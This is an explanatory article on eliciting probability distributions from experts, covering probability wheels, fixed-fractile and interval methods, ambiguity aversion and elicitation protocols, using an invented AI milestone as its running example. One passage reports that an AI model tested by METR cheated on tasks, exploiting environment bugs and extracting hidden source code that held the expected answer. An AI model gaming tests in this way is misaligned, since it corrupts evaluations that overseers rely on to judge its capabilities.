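# Eliciting quantile forecasts with probability wheels and fixed-fractile methods

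## What do fixed-value and fixed-fractile questions ask?

Probability elicitation turns what a person knows about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. An elicitor asks questions, and an expert answers them. A third person can then use the distribution, usually someone who has a decision to make and knows less about the quantity than the expert does. The quantity can be the sales of a new machine, the maintenance cost of an aircraft, or the date on which an AI system first manages some task.

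In the fixed-value method, the elicitor names a value and asks how likely the outcome is to fall at or below it, as in "What is the chance that this happens by the end of 2029?" In the fixed-fractile method, the elicitor names a probability and asks for the matching value, as in "By what date is there an even chance that this will have happened?" In principle, both methods produce the same cumulative probability curve, but in practice the curves often differ.

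The interview techniques for both come largely from the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes the group's practice and recommends a structured interview with a trained interviewer. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), written for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, details the procedure. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised the institute, and most of the manual's chapter on biases rests on their work. Much of the rest comes from sessions with clients. Staël von Holstein and Matheson are openly sceptical of laboratory studies with simple tasks, so when they call a technique effective, they often mean that it worked well for the group.

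A probability in this tradition describes what somebody knows. Two experts with different information can give different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken, where "information" means whatever makes a person change the number. Forecasts of a milestone need this interpretation because a milestone happens at most once, so there is no frequency to count. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1968 essay in which Howard makes the same point about space programmes, where a decision may depend on a single launch of a hundred-million-dollar rocket.

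### One curve, read in two directions

Call the uncertain quantity X. The cumulative curve F gives, for each value v, the probability that X turns out to be v or less:

F(v) = P(X ≤ v)

In one of the manual's examples, X is the demand for a machine. The curve's height at 35,000 is 0.65, so the expert puts a 65% chance on demand of at most 35,000 machines. The curve rises or stays level as v grows. The probability that X lands between two values a and b is F(b) − F(a), the amount the curve rises between them.

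The density of the same distribution is the slope of F, so it is high where F is steep. The area under the density between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them. A fractile, or quantile, is the value at which F reaches a given probability. In the example, the 0.65 fractile of demand is 35,000. The 0.5 fractile is the median, and the 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles are the lower and upper quartiles.

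Suppose the milestone is that an AI system completes software tasks that take a skilled person one working month, with 80% success, as judged by a named panel. An expert gives it a 35% chance by the end of 2027, 65% by the end of 2029, 85% by the end of 2032 and 92% by the end of 2040.

The four answers can be plotted as dots on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability from 0 to 1 up the side, and joined by a rising line. A fixed-value question gives a date, and the answer is the height of the line at that date. For the end of 2029, the height is 0.65. A fixed-fractile question gives a probability, and the answer is the date when the line reaches it. For a probability of 0.5, that date is the end of 2028 if straight lines join the dots. During the interview, nobody has the line yet. Each answer supplies one dot, and the elicitor fits a curve when there are enough of them.

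Now suppose that the elicitor asks the same invented expert for dates, and the expert puts the quartiles at the ends of 2027, 2028 and 2029. The median matches the earlier answers, but the cumulative probability at the end of 2027 falls from 35% to 25%, and at the end of 2029 it rises from 65% to 75%. The two years between those dates now hold 50% of the probability, up from 30% when the elicitor fixed the dates. A reader who saw only the second set of answers would think the expert was much more certain about the timing.

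### Numbers or bets

Staël von Holstein and Matheson sort elicitation techniques by what the expert supplies. In fixed-value methods, which they call "P-methods", the expert supplies probabilities for given values. In fixed-fractile methods, which they call "V-methods", the expert supplies values for given probabilities. In "PV-methods", neither is fixed, and the expert supplies both together by describing points on the curve or the whole curve.

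They also sort techniques by whether the expert answers directly, by giving a number, or indirectly, by choosing between bets. The elicitor adjusts the bets until the expert is indifferent between them. Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, explains that the elicitor infers the expert's degree of belief from these decisions. One bet can be on the uncertain event and the other on a separate chance event with known odds, or the two bets can be on different ranges of outcomes.

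| What the expert supplies | Direct answer | Bet against an outside chance | Comparison of outcomes with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probability (fixed value) | Cumulative probability | Probability wheel | Relative likelihoods |
| A value (fixed fractile) | Fractile | Probability wheel, or an event of known probability such as ten heads in a row | Interval technique |
| Both jointly | A drawn curve, or verbal labels that get numbers later | – | – |

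Relative likelihoods fit a little awkwardly among the indirect techniques because the expert gives a number for how many times likelier one event is than another. The joint methods have only direct forms. According to the manual, they are not a promising way to get a curve because experts can seldom draw their own uncertainty.

The probability wheel, a disc with two coloured sectors of adjustable size, appears in two rows because it can serve either method. In the fixed-value method, the elicitor holds the date at the end of 2029 and changes the size of the sector until the expert finds the two bets equally good. In the fixed-fractile method, the elicitor keeps the sector at a quarter of the disc and tries one date after another. Staël von Holstein and Matheson find the fixed-fractile wheel generally less effective, mainly because the expert has to think about a new event at every step, whereas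 the fixed-value wheel involves only one.

According to the manual, elicitors use bets instead of asking for the number because most people have trouble giving probabilities directly, and many of those who prefer to do so turn out to have little confidence in the numbers they gave first. Renooij agrees that direct numbers tend to be biased, but objects that indirect techniques are slow, and far too slow for someone who needs hundreds or thousands of probabilities for a computer model. The objection matters much less for one milestone and perhaps ten points on a curve.

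### The interview around the questions

The questions about dates and probabilities take up only part of the interview that Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend. They divide it into five phases:

- **Motivating.** The elicitor explains the purpose and looks for reasons the expert might have to shade the answers. In the manual's sample interview, a close simulation of a real one, a marketing man says cheerfully that in his years as a salesman he beat his own estimates by 400% every year. The elicitor now knows which way his numbers will lean.
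- **Structuring.** The two of them define the quantity exactly and choose a scale that the expert finds natural.
- **Conditioning.** The elicitor draws out what the expert knows and works against likely biases, for instance by asking for a story that would explain an extreme outcome.
- **Encoding.** The expert's judgment becomes numbers, mostly by way of the wheel.
- **Verifying.** The elicitor checks whether the expert really believes the curve.

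A typical interview lasts 30 to 90 minutes. In about half of cases, the work before encoding takes longer than the encoding. Renooij also counts five stages but divides the process differently, with one stage for training the expert in probability judgments, partly on events whose true frequencies the elicitor can look up.

The sample interview shows why structuring matters. Early on, the marketing man gives 2,000 machines as the outside limit for yearly sales. It later emerges that he has been thinking only of sales for accounting. When he includes other uses, his high figure rises to 3,000. This is because he is now estimating a different quantity, not because he has learned anything new about the market or because his uncertainty about it has changed.

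### Would a clairvoyant know what to answer?

The manual uses the clairvoyance test to catch this. A quantity is well defined if someone who knows the future could state its value as a single number without asking what the elicitor means. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask which wheat, how much of it, on what day, at which exchange, and whether the elicitor wants the buying or the selling price. The cost of 10,000 bushels of wheat when the Chicago Commodity Exchange closes on 30 June 1980 has a single value.

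The invented milestone does not pass as it stands. It names a panel, so the clairvoyant knows whose verdict to report, but not whether to give the date of the test or of the verdict. "Software tasks" could mean tidy exercises with automatic scoring or a month's work in a company's old, badly documented code. The definition also needs to specify who picks the tasks, how well the skilled person knows the code beforehand, whether a system counts if its developer never releases it, and how to treat runs in which the system cheats.

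That last question was decisive when METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

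METR's standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives a horizon above 270 hours, and excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

If a working month is 160 hours, the model falls well short of it under one rule, handling tasks of about a day and a half. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the figure under another rule at nearly seven full-time weeks. The comparison with the invented milestone is loose because the milestone requires 80% success, and a horizon at 80% is shorter than one at 50%. The tasks in METR's test also take people a day at most, according to Transformer, so 270 hours is far outside the test's range. Still, two experts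 who agreed on every fact about this model could have disagreed about whether it had passed the one-month mark at 50%, because one counted the cheating runs and the other did not. An elicitor who had not specified the rule would have recorded that disagreement as a difference in their beliefs about AI.

The invented milestone therefore needs more rules to be workable. The panel picks the tasks in advance and fixes the wording of the instructions, since METR believes that prompts and wording also affect how often a model cheats. A run with cheating counts as a failure. Unreleased systems count if the panel can test them, and the milestone's date is the day the successful test ends. Other rules would also work, as long as the expert knows them before the first question.

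### A date that may never come

Next year's sales will be some number, even if the number is zero. A milestone need not have a date at all. Suppose that T is the date on which it happens, and treat "never" as later than every date on the calendar. The curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t) then climbs towards a ceiling

L = 1 − P(never)

and if the expert thinks "never" possible, the ceiling lies below 1. The area under the density is then L too, and the missing area is the chance that the milestone never happens.

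Fixed-value questions still work when the expert thinks the milestone may never happen, because the probability that it happens by the end of 2040 is still defined. Fixed-fractile questions may have no answer. Suppose a second invented expert, a sceptic, gives a 60% chance that the milestone never happens. The sceptic's curve levels off at 0.4, so it never reaches 0.5 and there is no median date. If the elicitor asks for one anyway, the sceptic may answer the easier question of when the milestone would happen if it did, without saying so. The curve for that question is F(t)/L, which does rise to 1. Its median is the date at which F(t) reaches half of L, here 0.2, so the sceptic's "median" would be a date by which the sceptic gives the milestone only a 20% chance of happening.

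The first invented expert has a milder form of the problem. An answer of 92% by the end of 2040 leaves 8% for later dates and "never" combined, and the four answers do not show how the 8% is divided between them. The 0.95 fractile exists only if the expert gives "never" a probability of 5% or less. The elicitor can find out by asking directly for the probability of "never". When the expert bets on ranges of dates, the last range has to be "after this date, or never". Otherwise, the expert will be betting as if the milestone were certain to happen.

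When a question involves dates, people can also overlook how much time it covers. For example, Staël von Holstein and Matheson note that people may give a major war in the Middle East much the same probability whether the period is the next month or the next year. Their probabilities are then too high for short periods and too low for long ones, so a milestone's cumulative curve would start too high and climb too slowly. Staël von Holstein and Matheson suggest asking about periods of several lengths and, if the answers hardly differ, discussing this with the expert and inviting a revision.

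## How does the probability wheel measure a probability?

The probability wheel is a disc with a blue sector and an orange sector, and a fixed pointer at the centre shows where a spin ends. The chance that a spin ends on orange equals the orange share of the disc.

Suppose the elicitor offers the expert two bets. One pays $100 if the milestone happens by the end of 2029, and the other pays $100 if the wheel's pointer lands on orange. The expert picks one, the elicitor changes the size of the orange sector, and the expert picks again.

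| Orange sector | The expert would rather bet on | So the expert's probability is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | the milestone | above 20% |
| 90% | the wheel | between 20% and 90% |
| 50% | the milestone | between 50% and 90% |
| 75% | the wheel | between 50% and 75% |
| 65% | either | 65% |

At 65% the expert has reached the indifference point, and the elicitor plots 0.65 above the end of 2029.

Staël von Holstein and Matheson start with a sector that is much too small and then try one that is much too large. Starting at 50% could be faster, but two easy choices make the expert comfortable before the hard ones. They also start with a value of the uncertain quantity that they don't expect to be extreme, and avoid any value that might seem significant to the expert, since it could become an anchor.

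In practice the indifference point can be hard to find. In the manual's sample interview, the marketing man prefers to bet on sales above 1,000 machines when the wheel is at 20%, and on the wheel when it is at 80%. At 35% he says he will have to think. When the interviewer asks whether he would let a coin decide, he declines and stays with the sales. At 45% he would flip the coin. The coin question is useful because someone can find a choice difficult and still lean one way.

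The elicitor also has to record the answer for the right event. The marketing man was betting on sales above 1,000, so his 45% means a 55% chance of sales at or below 1,000. But the manual lists his answer as a 45% probability of sales below 1,000, which looks like a mistake.

McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, a textbook in the same tradition, recommend a check that would help here. After reading the percentage off a scale on the back of the wheel, they reverse the question. An expert who is indifferent between betting on the milestone and betting on orange should also be indifferent between betting on "later than 2029, or never" and betting on blue. In their experience, the reversed question frequently makes experts rethink and adjust their answers.

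### Why indifference gives a probability

Let p be the expert's probability for the milestone and w the orange share of the wheel. Let V be what the prize is worth to the expert, and v what it is worth to end up without it. When the two bets are equally good,

wV + (1 − w)v = pV + (1 − p)v

which rearranges to (w − p)(V − v) = 0. The expert would rather have the prize than not, so V − v isn't zero, and w must equal p. The value of the prize has dropped out. Renooij illustrates this with a doctor who wins a two-week holiday or gets only a chocolate bar, depending in one lottery on the length of a patient's tumour and in the other on a chance that the elicitor sets. Nobody needs to know how much the doctor likes holidays.

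The value of the prize doesn't cancel out if the elicitor compares the uncertain bet with a sure sum. In Renooij's version of that gamble, the bet pays $10,000 if the event happens and $1 if it doesn't, and the elicitor varies the sure sum x until the expert is indifferent. The elicitor then solves x = 10,000p + 1(1 − p) for p. If the expert's probability is 65%, the bet pays about $6,500 on average, but a cautious expert might accept $4,000 to avoid the risk of getting almost nothing. The formula would then give a probability of 40%. With the wheel, both options are gambles for the same prize, so caution about gambling in general doesn't favour either.

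Indifference at a single setting would not by itself show that an expert has assigned the milestone a probability. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), gives the example of a person who judges every bet by its worst outcome. This person is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails without giving either a probability, because the worst outcome is the same for both. On the wheel, the same person would be indifferent at both 20% and 90%. An expert who prefers the milestone at 20% and the wheel at 90% is evidently paying attention to the chances, so the two easy questions also test for this.

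### "Which is more likely?"

The elicitor can leave out the prize and ask which event is more likely, reaching the milestone by the end of 2029 or landing on orange on the next spin. Staël von Holstein and Matheson introduce the wheel this way and say that rephrasing the question as a choice of bets sometimes helps. McNamee and Celona start with the bet. An expert who reasons consistently and cares only about winning the prize will give the same answer to both questions.

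A bet gives "more likely" a practical meaning. Ellsberg takes an example from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, in which two cricket captains throw a die to decide who bats first. Australia does if it lands on one, and England does otherwise. Shackle thought the only meaningful answer to who would bat first was "We do not know". Ellsberg replies that most people would bet on England and offer good odds. Their willingness to bet shows what they mean by "probably", and people can bet in the same way on events that have no statistics.

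The plain question has no prize to distort the answer, and it also works for experts who find betting distasteful. However, experts may start to read "likely" as "plausible" or "what I expect to happen", and they lose nothing by doing so. The prize in a typical interview is invented, so the loss is only imagined, but it still makes the expert think about a choice.

### What the wheel makes easier, and small probabilities

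An expert can use the wheel without naming a number. Both colours are always in view, so the expert can see that raising the probability of the milestone lowers the probability that it won't happen. Staël von Holstein and Matheson value this enough to keep using the wheel as long as they can, even with experts who could switch to giving numbers. They also mention a horizontal bar with a movable marker and an imaginary urn of 1,000 balls in two colours, but their experts found the wheel easier to picture.

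Renooij is less convinced, because an expert may realise that the game is a disguised request to estimate the orange share, and the wheel then loses its advantage over asking for a number. Something similar happens late in the manual's own interview, when the marketing man looks at a small orange sector, asks "Is that about 5%?" and accepts the setting after the interviewer says yes. Renooij adds that researchers have not settled whether the wheel helps people to visualise probabilities. Evidence from outcomes would be needed to show whether it produces better distributions than other methods.

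The wheel also measures extreme probabilities poorly. A 1% sector is 3.6 degrees wide and a 0.1% sector about a third of a degree, and few people can see a difference between sectors that narrow. Staël von Holstein and Matheson put the useful range at roughly 10% to 90%, although their interviewer goes down to 5%. The invented expert's 8% for "after 2040, or never" falls just outside the range.

For smaller probabilities, the elicitor can ask for a fraction or for odds, because most people can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 more easily than 0.01 from 0.001. Odds of m to n in favour of an event correspond to a probability of m/(m + n), so 1 to 99 is the same as 1 in 100. These answers also need checking. The marketing man first gives sales above 3,000 machines 1 chance in 10, but later prefers to bet on the wheel when it is set at 5%, which implies a probability below 5%. The interviewer tells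 him that early answers about odds often overstate the chance of an extreme outcome.

The elicitor can also replace the wheel with a rarer chance event:

- **An urn.** One orange ball among 1,000 stands for a probability of 0.001, and the elicitor can add balls one at a time.
- **A run of coin tosses.** Ten heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and each additional head halves it.
- **A poker hand.** This suits experts who play. The manual gives a royal flush as roughly 1 in 65,000, but that is the chance of being dealt any straight flush in five cards. A royal flush is ten times rarer, about 1 in 650,000.
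- **A chart of a million squares.** The expert imagines that a random mechanism picks one square from a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, and the elicitor marks as many squares as the comparison needs.

An urn or a chart works like the wheel, because the elicitor can adjust the chance while the event being assessed stays fixed. A chance such as ten heads in a row has only one probability, so the elicitor must either change the event until the expert judges the two equally likely, which is a fixed-fractile method, or go through a list of such chances until the expert finds one that matches the event.

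In the experience of Staël von Holstein and Matheson, breaking a rare event into steps usually works even better. If an event needs three things to happen, with a probability of 0.2 for the first, 0.3 for the second given the first, and 0.1 for the third given both, its probability is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006. The wheel can be used to measure each of the three probabilities. But the errors also multiply, so an expert who overstates each probability by half gets a product more than three times the correct value.

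### Known chances against unknown ones

The equation above assumes that the expert values a 65% chance the same whether it comes from a wheel or from a judgment about the future. Ellsberg gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines two urns, each with 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A person wins $100 for drawing the colour they bet on. Most of the people he informally asked didn't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred the urn with the known ratio both when betting on red and when betting on black. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours.

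No probabilities fit the majority's choices, because if red is less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, black must be more likely there. Ellsberg concludes that an observer cannot infer probabilities for such events from these people's bets. Economists call the majority's preference ambiguity aversion. It differs from a dislike of risk, since both urns are risky. In the probability wheel method, the orange sector corresponds to the known urn and the milestone to the unknown one.

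Suppose the invented expert believes in a 65% chance but also dislikes unknown odds. The expert might be indifferent at 60% instead of 65% when the bet is on the milestone by the end of 2029, and at 30% instead of 35% when the bet is on "later than 2029, or never". The elicitor sees only the two answers, which add up to 90%, while the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 100%. McNamee and Celona's reversed question therefore also tests for ambiguity aversion, as long as the elicitor finds a new indifference point for the reversed bet instead of subtracting the first answer from 100%.

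The two answers still limit the milestone's probability to a range if dislike of unknown odds can only lower an answer. In that case, the probability of the milestone is at least 60% and the probability of its absence is at least 30%, so the milestone's probability is between 60% and 70%. Splitting the missing 10 points equally gives 65%, but this assumes that the expert dislikes both bets equally, which may not be true.

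An elicitor can also show the expert what is wrong with the pair of answers by letting a coin decide whether the expert bets on the milestone or against it. Ellsberg mentions that some of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's experiments similarly allowed people to choose their colour at random. With the coin, the chance of winning is exactly half, whatever the probability of the milestone, because ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Yet the expert has valued the two bets as if they were wheels set to 60% and 30%, which average 45%. Some experts will revise their answers when they see this, but others may still prefer the known chance.

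Delayed payment can also produce the same shortfall. The wheel can pay today, but the bets for and against the milestone cannot pay until the end of 2029 if both are to pay on the same day. If the expert values a prize at that date at nine-tenths of the same prize today, answers of 65% and 35% shrink to 58.5% and 31.5%, which also add up to 90%. The elicitor should say at the start that the wheel's prize will be paid at the end of 2029 too.

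An experimenter using an urn can assume from symmetry that people find red and black equally likely. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* that real events lack this symmetry, and they construct measures that don't require knowing what the person believes. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) generalise the idea to sets of events whose unknown probabilities cancel out. An event and its complement are a simple example, since p and 1 − p add up to 1 for any p.

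The probabilities for an event and its complement can also sum to 100% when the answers are wrong. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* reports, alongside ambiguity aversion, a tendency to treat uncertain events as if they were closer to fifty-fifty. Suppose an expert's answers are only 80% as far from one half as the underlying beliefs. Then 65% becomes 62% and 35% becomes 38%, and the sum is still 100%. Asking about three periods reveals the problem. The invented expert believes the milestone has a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 30% in 2028 or 2029, and 35% later or never. The pull towards one half changes these to 38%, 34% and 38%, which sum to 110%. Ambiguity aversion lowers this three-way sum, so the two effects can cancel out, and the elicitor needs the two-way sum as well.

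In the 2018 paper, Baillon and colleagues found that time pressure made people worse at distinguishing between levels of likelihood, though it did not increase their dislike of ambiguity. This is a good reason not to hurry an expert through the wheel questions.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed ambiguity aversion in an experiment where 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets. One asset paid in a state with a known probability of one third, and the other two paid in states with unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. On average the aversion was mild. A model with ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 43% of the people, while a model that gave each state a fixed probability of one third better explained those of 45%. A standard correction of, say, five points would therefore be wrong for many experts, so the elicitor has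 to check each one. The direction of the bias can also depend on whether people stand to gain or lose. In the experiment in *Decision under ambiguity* (2012), the probabilities implied by people's choices added up to too little for gains but not for losses.

### A prize that changes its worth

A programmer who expects to lose work once AI can do a month of programming may have a greater need for $100 after that milestone. Someone who expects the world to be rich by then may need the money less. Ellsberg notes the general difficulty that choices between bets depend on what people prefer as well as what they expect.

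Let a be the worth of the prize if the milestone has happened by the end of 2029, and b its worth if it hasn't. A prize from the wheel can arrive in either world, while a prize from the milestone bet arrives only in the first. The expert is indifferent when

w[pa + (1 − p)b] = pa

and this gives

w/(1 − w) = p/(1 − p) × a/b

The odds that the elicitor reads off the wheel are the expert's real odds multiplied by a/b. If the expert believes the probability is 65% but the prize is worth half as much after the milestone, the indifference point is 48%. If the prize is worth twice as much, it is 79%.

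Reversing the question doesn't help here. With the prize at half its worth, the expert would be indifferent at 52% when betting against the milestone, and 48% and 52% add up to 100%. Raising the prize doesn't help either if a and b grow in proportion. Ellsberg lists the statistician Leonard Savage's rule that the event on which people prefer to stake a prize should not depend on the prize's size. This expert would obey the rule in every bet and still give a misleading answer.

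For small prizes the distortion is probably modest. To move an answer from 65% to 60%, the prize would have to lose about a fifth of its worth when the milestone happens, and there is no obvious reason why $100 would do that for most experts. The elicitor can try different prizes, such as money and a good dinner. If the indifference point moves, the prize is affecting the answer, but a steady answer doesn't prove that it isn't. For a catastrophe that nobody would survive to collect on, a is zero, and the expert should choose the wheel however small the orange sector is. The elicitor then has to ask whether the catastrophe or the wheel landing on orange is more likely, instead of offering a bet.

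### Experts who won't bet, or who want to win

Some bets are offensive. Doctors have objected to lotteries in which, as Renooij puts it, they might win "a two-week holiday if a patient dies". The elicitor can make the same comparison without a prize by asking the doctor which is more likely, the patient's death or the wheel landing on orange.

Loyalty is harder to deal with. When the interviewer in the manual offers the marketing man a bet on sales below 800 machines, he says he doesn't like to bet on that kind of thing. He wouldn't mind such a low target, but he doubts management would approve the project with it. The interviewer first asks him to recall a target that looked easy but that the company missed, and he recalls that the last two or three programmes went that way. Then the interviewer asks him to imagine that he has been promoted to another part of the company and can only watch.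 Now he agrees to bet. He chooses the wheel at 45% and at 25%, and at about 20% he would flip a coin to choose between the wheel and the sales bet.

The imagined promotion lets him bet against his own product, but his real job hasn't changed, and he still wants the project to go ahead. An expert whose employer is racing towards a milestone could be in a similar position. McNamee and Celona report that experts accept the wheel readily in almost all cases, particularly when they know that their superiors have approved the interview. But an expert who accepts the wheel may still be biased, and a boss's approval could even strengthen the wish to give a welcome answer.

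Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, deal with the problem before the interview by making impartiality a criterion for choosing experts. This can exclude the people who know most. In a nuclear safety study they describe, an employee of a pump manufacturer had information the panel lacked about how a pump performed under severe stress. The organisers let him testify but kept him off the panel, whose members weighed his evidence and gave the probabilities themselves.

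## How do fixed-fractile methods find medians and quartiles?

In the interval technique, the expert bets on one part of the range of outcomes against another, so the elicitor doesn't need a wheel. The elicitor splits the range in two and asks which part the expert would rather bet on, for the same prize. The elicitor then moves the dividing value to make the chosen part smaller and asks again. Once the expert has no preference, each part has a probability of one half, and the dividing value is the median. Splitting the range below the median in the same way gives the lower quartile, and splitting the range above it gives the upper quartile.

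Staël von Holstein and Matheson present the fixed-fractile method as a game of roulette. The expert has one chip and wins an imaginary $1,000 if the outcome falls in the range where the chip lies. In their illustration, the median is 230 and the quartiles are 200 and 270.

| Purpose of the bet | One choice | The other choice |
|---|---|---|
| Find the median | Below 230 | Above 230 |
| Find the lower quartile | Below 200 | 200 to 230 |
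| Find the upper quartile | 230 to 270 | Above 270 |
| Check the answers | Inside: 200 to 270 | Outside: below 200 or above 270 |

The last bet checks the earlier answers and adds no new point to the curve. The median and the two quartiles create four ranges, each with a probability of one quarter, so the quantity should be equally likely to fall inside or outside the quartiles. If the expert prefers to bet on one of these, the answers are inconsistent, and the elicitor reviews them with the expert.

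In the manual's sample dialogue about the manufacturing cost of a new machine, the expert bets on a cost above $3,600, then on a cost below $3,800, and is indifferent at $3,700. The quartiles are $3,100 and $4,400. But the expert's first answer was to bet on a cost above $4,000, which is inconsistent with the later bet on a cost below $3,800. The manual probably has an error, because the interviewer responds to that first answer by lowering the dividing value, as if the expert had said "below".

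The dialogue also covers an expert who finds "inside" more likely than "outside" and so moves the quartiles to $3,200 and $4,300. The interviewer then asks whether each new value still splits its half of the range evenly. The correction makes the answers consistent, but it also narrows the distribution, which makes the error worse if the quartiles were already too close together.

### Three equal parts

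The elicitor can also find the tertiles, the two values where the cumulative curve reaches 1/3 and 2/3, by splitting the range into three parts and adjusting them until the expert finds all three equally likely. The expert ranks the parts by likelihood, and the elicitor shrinks the most likely, enlarges the least likely and keeps the other about the same size. When two parts tie, the elicitor shrinks or enlarges both and does the opposite to the remaining part. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise against using more than three parts.

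*The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), combines tertiles with a median. In its example, an expert estimates a percentage that can be anything from 0% to 50%, giving a median of 20% and tertiles of 15% and 24%. The elicitor then checks that the expert considers the three ranges (0–15%, 15–24% and 24–50%) equally good bets, and that "below 20%" is as good a bet as "above 20%".

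To avoid confusing experts, Dstl asks for the "most likely" value and records it as the median. But the most likely value is the mode, the peak of the density, and it equals the median only for some distributions, such as symmetric ones with a single peak. For dates, the two can be far apart. On the wheel, the invented expert gave the milestone a 35% chance by the end of 2027 and another 30% over the next two years. If the interview is in late 2026 and the expert spreads the 35% evenly from then to the end of 2027, the most likely calendar year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2028. An elicitor who recorded 2027 as the median would make the forecast about a year too early.

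Quartiles can confuse experts too. In 2011, Dstl tried the interval technique, which it calls the bisection method, on four analysts estimating the shortest road distance between Wembley Stadium and Old Trafford. The analysts said they struggled at first to understand what the elicitor wanted when asking for the lower and upper quartiles. Bets on ranges make this easier because the elicitor can avoid the word "quartile".

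### Asking for percentiles directly

The elicitor can also ask for the value directly, as in "By what date is there a 10% chance that this will have happened?" Elicitors commonly ask for the 5th, 10th, 50th, 90th and 95th percentiles, which are the fractiles at probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and so on.

In Cooke's Classical Model, a method for combining the judgments of several experts, analysts ask each expert for percentiles directly. They usually ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th, and sometimes also for the 25th and 75th (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). The experts also answer the same kind of question about "seed" quantities, whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. Experts who do better on these get more weight in the combined distribution.

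The method assumes a continuous quantity, so the percentiles must strictly increase. Hanea and Nane show how this assumption can fail when an expert estimates how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If the median is one reef, the 5th percentile has to be lower, and the only lower number is zero. Taken literally, a 5th percentile of zero means a 5% chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. Estimating dates for milestones can raise a similar problem. If the panel tests AI systems only once a year, an expert who gives the next test a 45% chance of success will name the same day for the 5th, 10th and 25th percentiles. The elicitor should then ask for the probability of success at each test.

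The elicitor can also use a wheel held at one setting instead of stating a percentage. With the orange sector at 25%, the invented expert might prefer the wheel to a bet on the milestone by the end of 2026. The expert would prefer a bet on the milestone by the end of 2027, having given that a 35% chance. The elicitor tries dates in between until the expert is indifferent between the two bets, and that date is the lower quartile. Staël von Holstein and Matheson prefer to fix the date, but unlike the interval technique, this method can find the lower quartile without first finding a median.

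### Which protocols use which questions?

| Protocol | Questions |
|---|---|
| The Stanford Research Institute's interview | Mostly the wheel with fixed values, then the interval technique as a check |
| Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) | Quartiles, tertiles or chips for each expert, and probabilities of fixed ranges for the group |
| Cooke's Classical Model | Three or five percentiles, asked for directly |
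| Delphi method | Quartiles, which experts revise over several rounds after anonymous feedback |

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF for groups of experts. The table follows O'Hagan's *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (2023) in which questions go to individuals and which go to the group. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), individuals usually give a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles. The Delphi entry follows *Had enough of experts?* (2024), but people have also used Delphi for single-number estimates.

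SHELF's "roulette method" differs from the roulette game in the manual. In SHELF, the elicitor divides the range into bins of equal width, and the expert distributes perhaps 20 chips among them, so each chip stands for 5%. This is a fixed-value method because the elicitor chooses the bins and the expert supplies the probabilities. In the manual's game, the expert has a single chip and the boundaries move.

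Practitioners disagree about whether quartiles or chips are easier. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports using both and preferring chips, which the experts found more intuitive. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, gives an argument for quantiles. Each is clearly defined by what the expert does, so the elicitor can guide the expert through the questions step by step and check that the expert understands them.

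### How errors build up

With the interval technique, a mistake in the median carries over to the quartiles. Suppose an expert is indifferent between the two sides of a value that, given what the expert knows, has only 45% of the probability below it. If the expert then splits the upper part into equally likely halves, the supposed upper quartile has a cumulative probability of 0.45 + 0.55/2 = 0.725 instead of 0.75. If the expert splits the lower part with only 45% of its probability below the dividing value, the supposed lower quartile has a cumulative probability of 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, instead of 0.25.

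These errors are still tolerable, but they grow with every split. The elicitor could reach very rare outcomes by repeatedly splitting the lowest part. Ten even splits leave a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, about 1 in 1,000. If every split has 45% below it instead of 50%, the probability is 0.45¹⁰, about 1 in 2,900. With 55% each time, it is about 1 in 400. Staël von Holstein and Matheson therefore consider it usually pointless to continue past the quartiles. They add that experts tend to find the quartiles by adjusting too little from the median, which makes the distribution too narrow.

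A session with a computer program, included in the manual, shows how unstable the outer fractiles can be. The program used the interval technique to find five fractiles, each by two different routes. The user, under Staël von Holstein's own name, was estimating the future sales of a product. The two routes gave medians of 180 and 179. For the 5/6 fractile, the value that sales have a one in six chance of exceeding, he first got 230 by splitting the range above the upper tertile in two, and later got 290 by splitting the range above the median into three.

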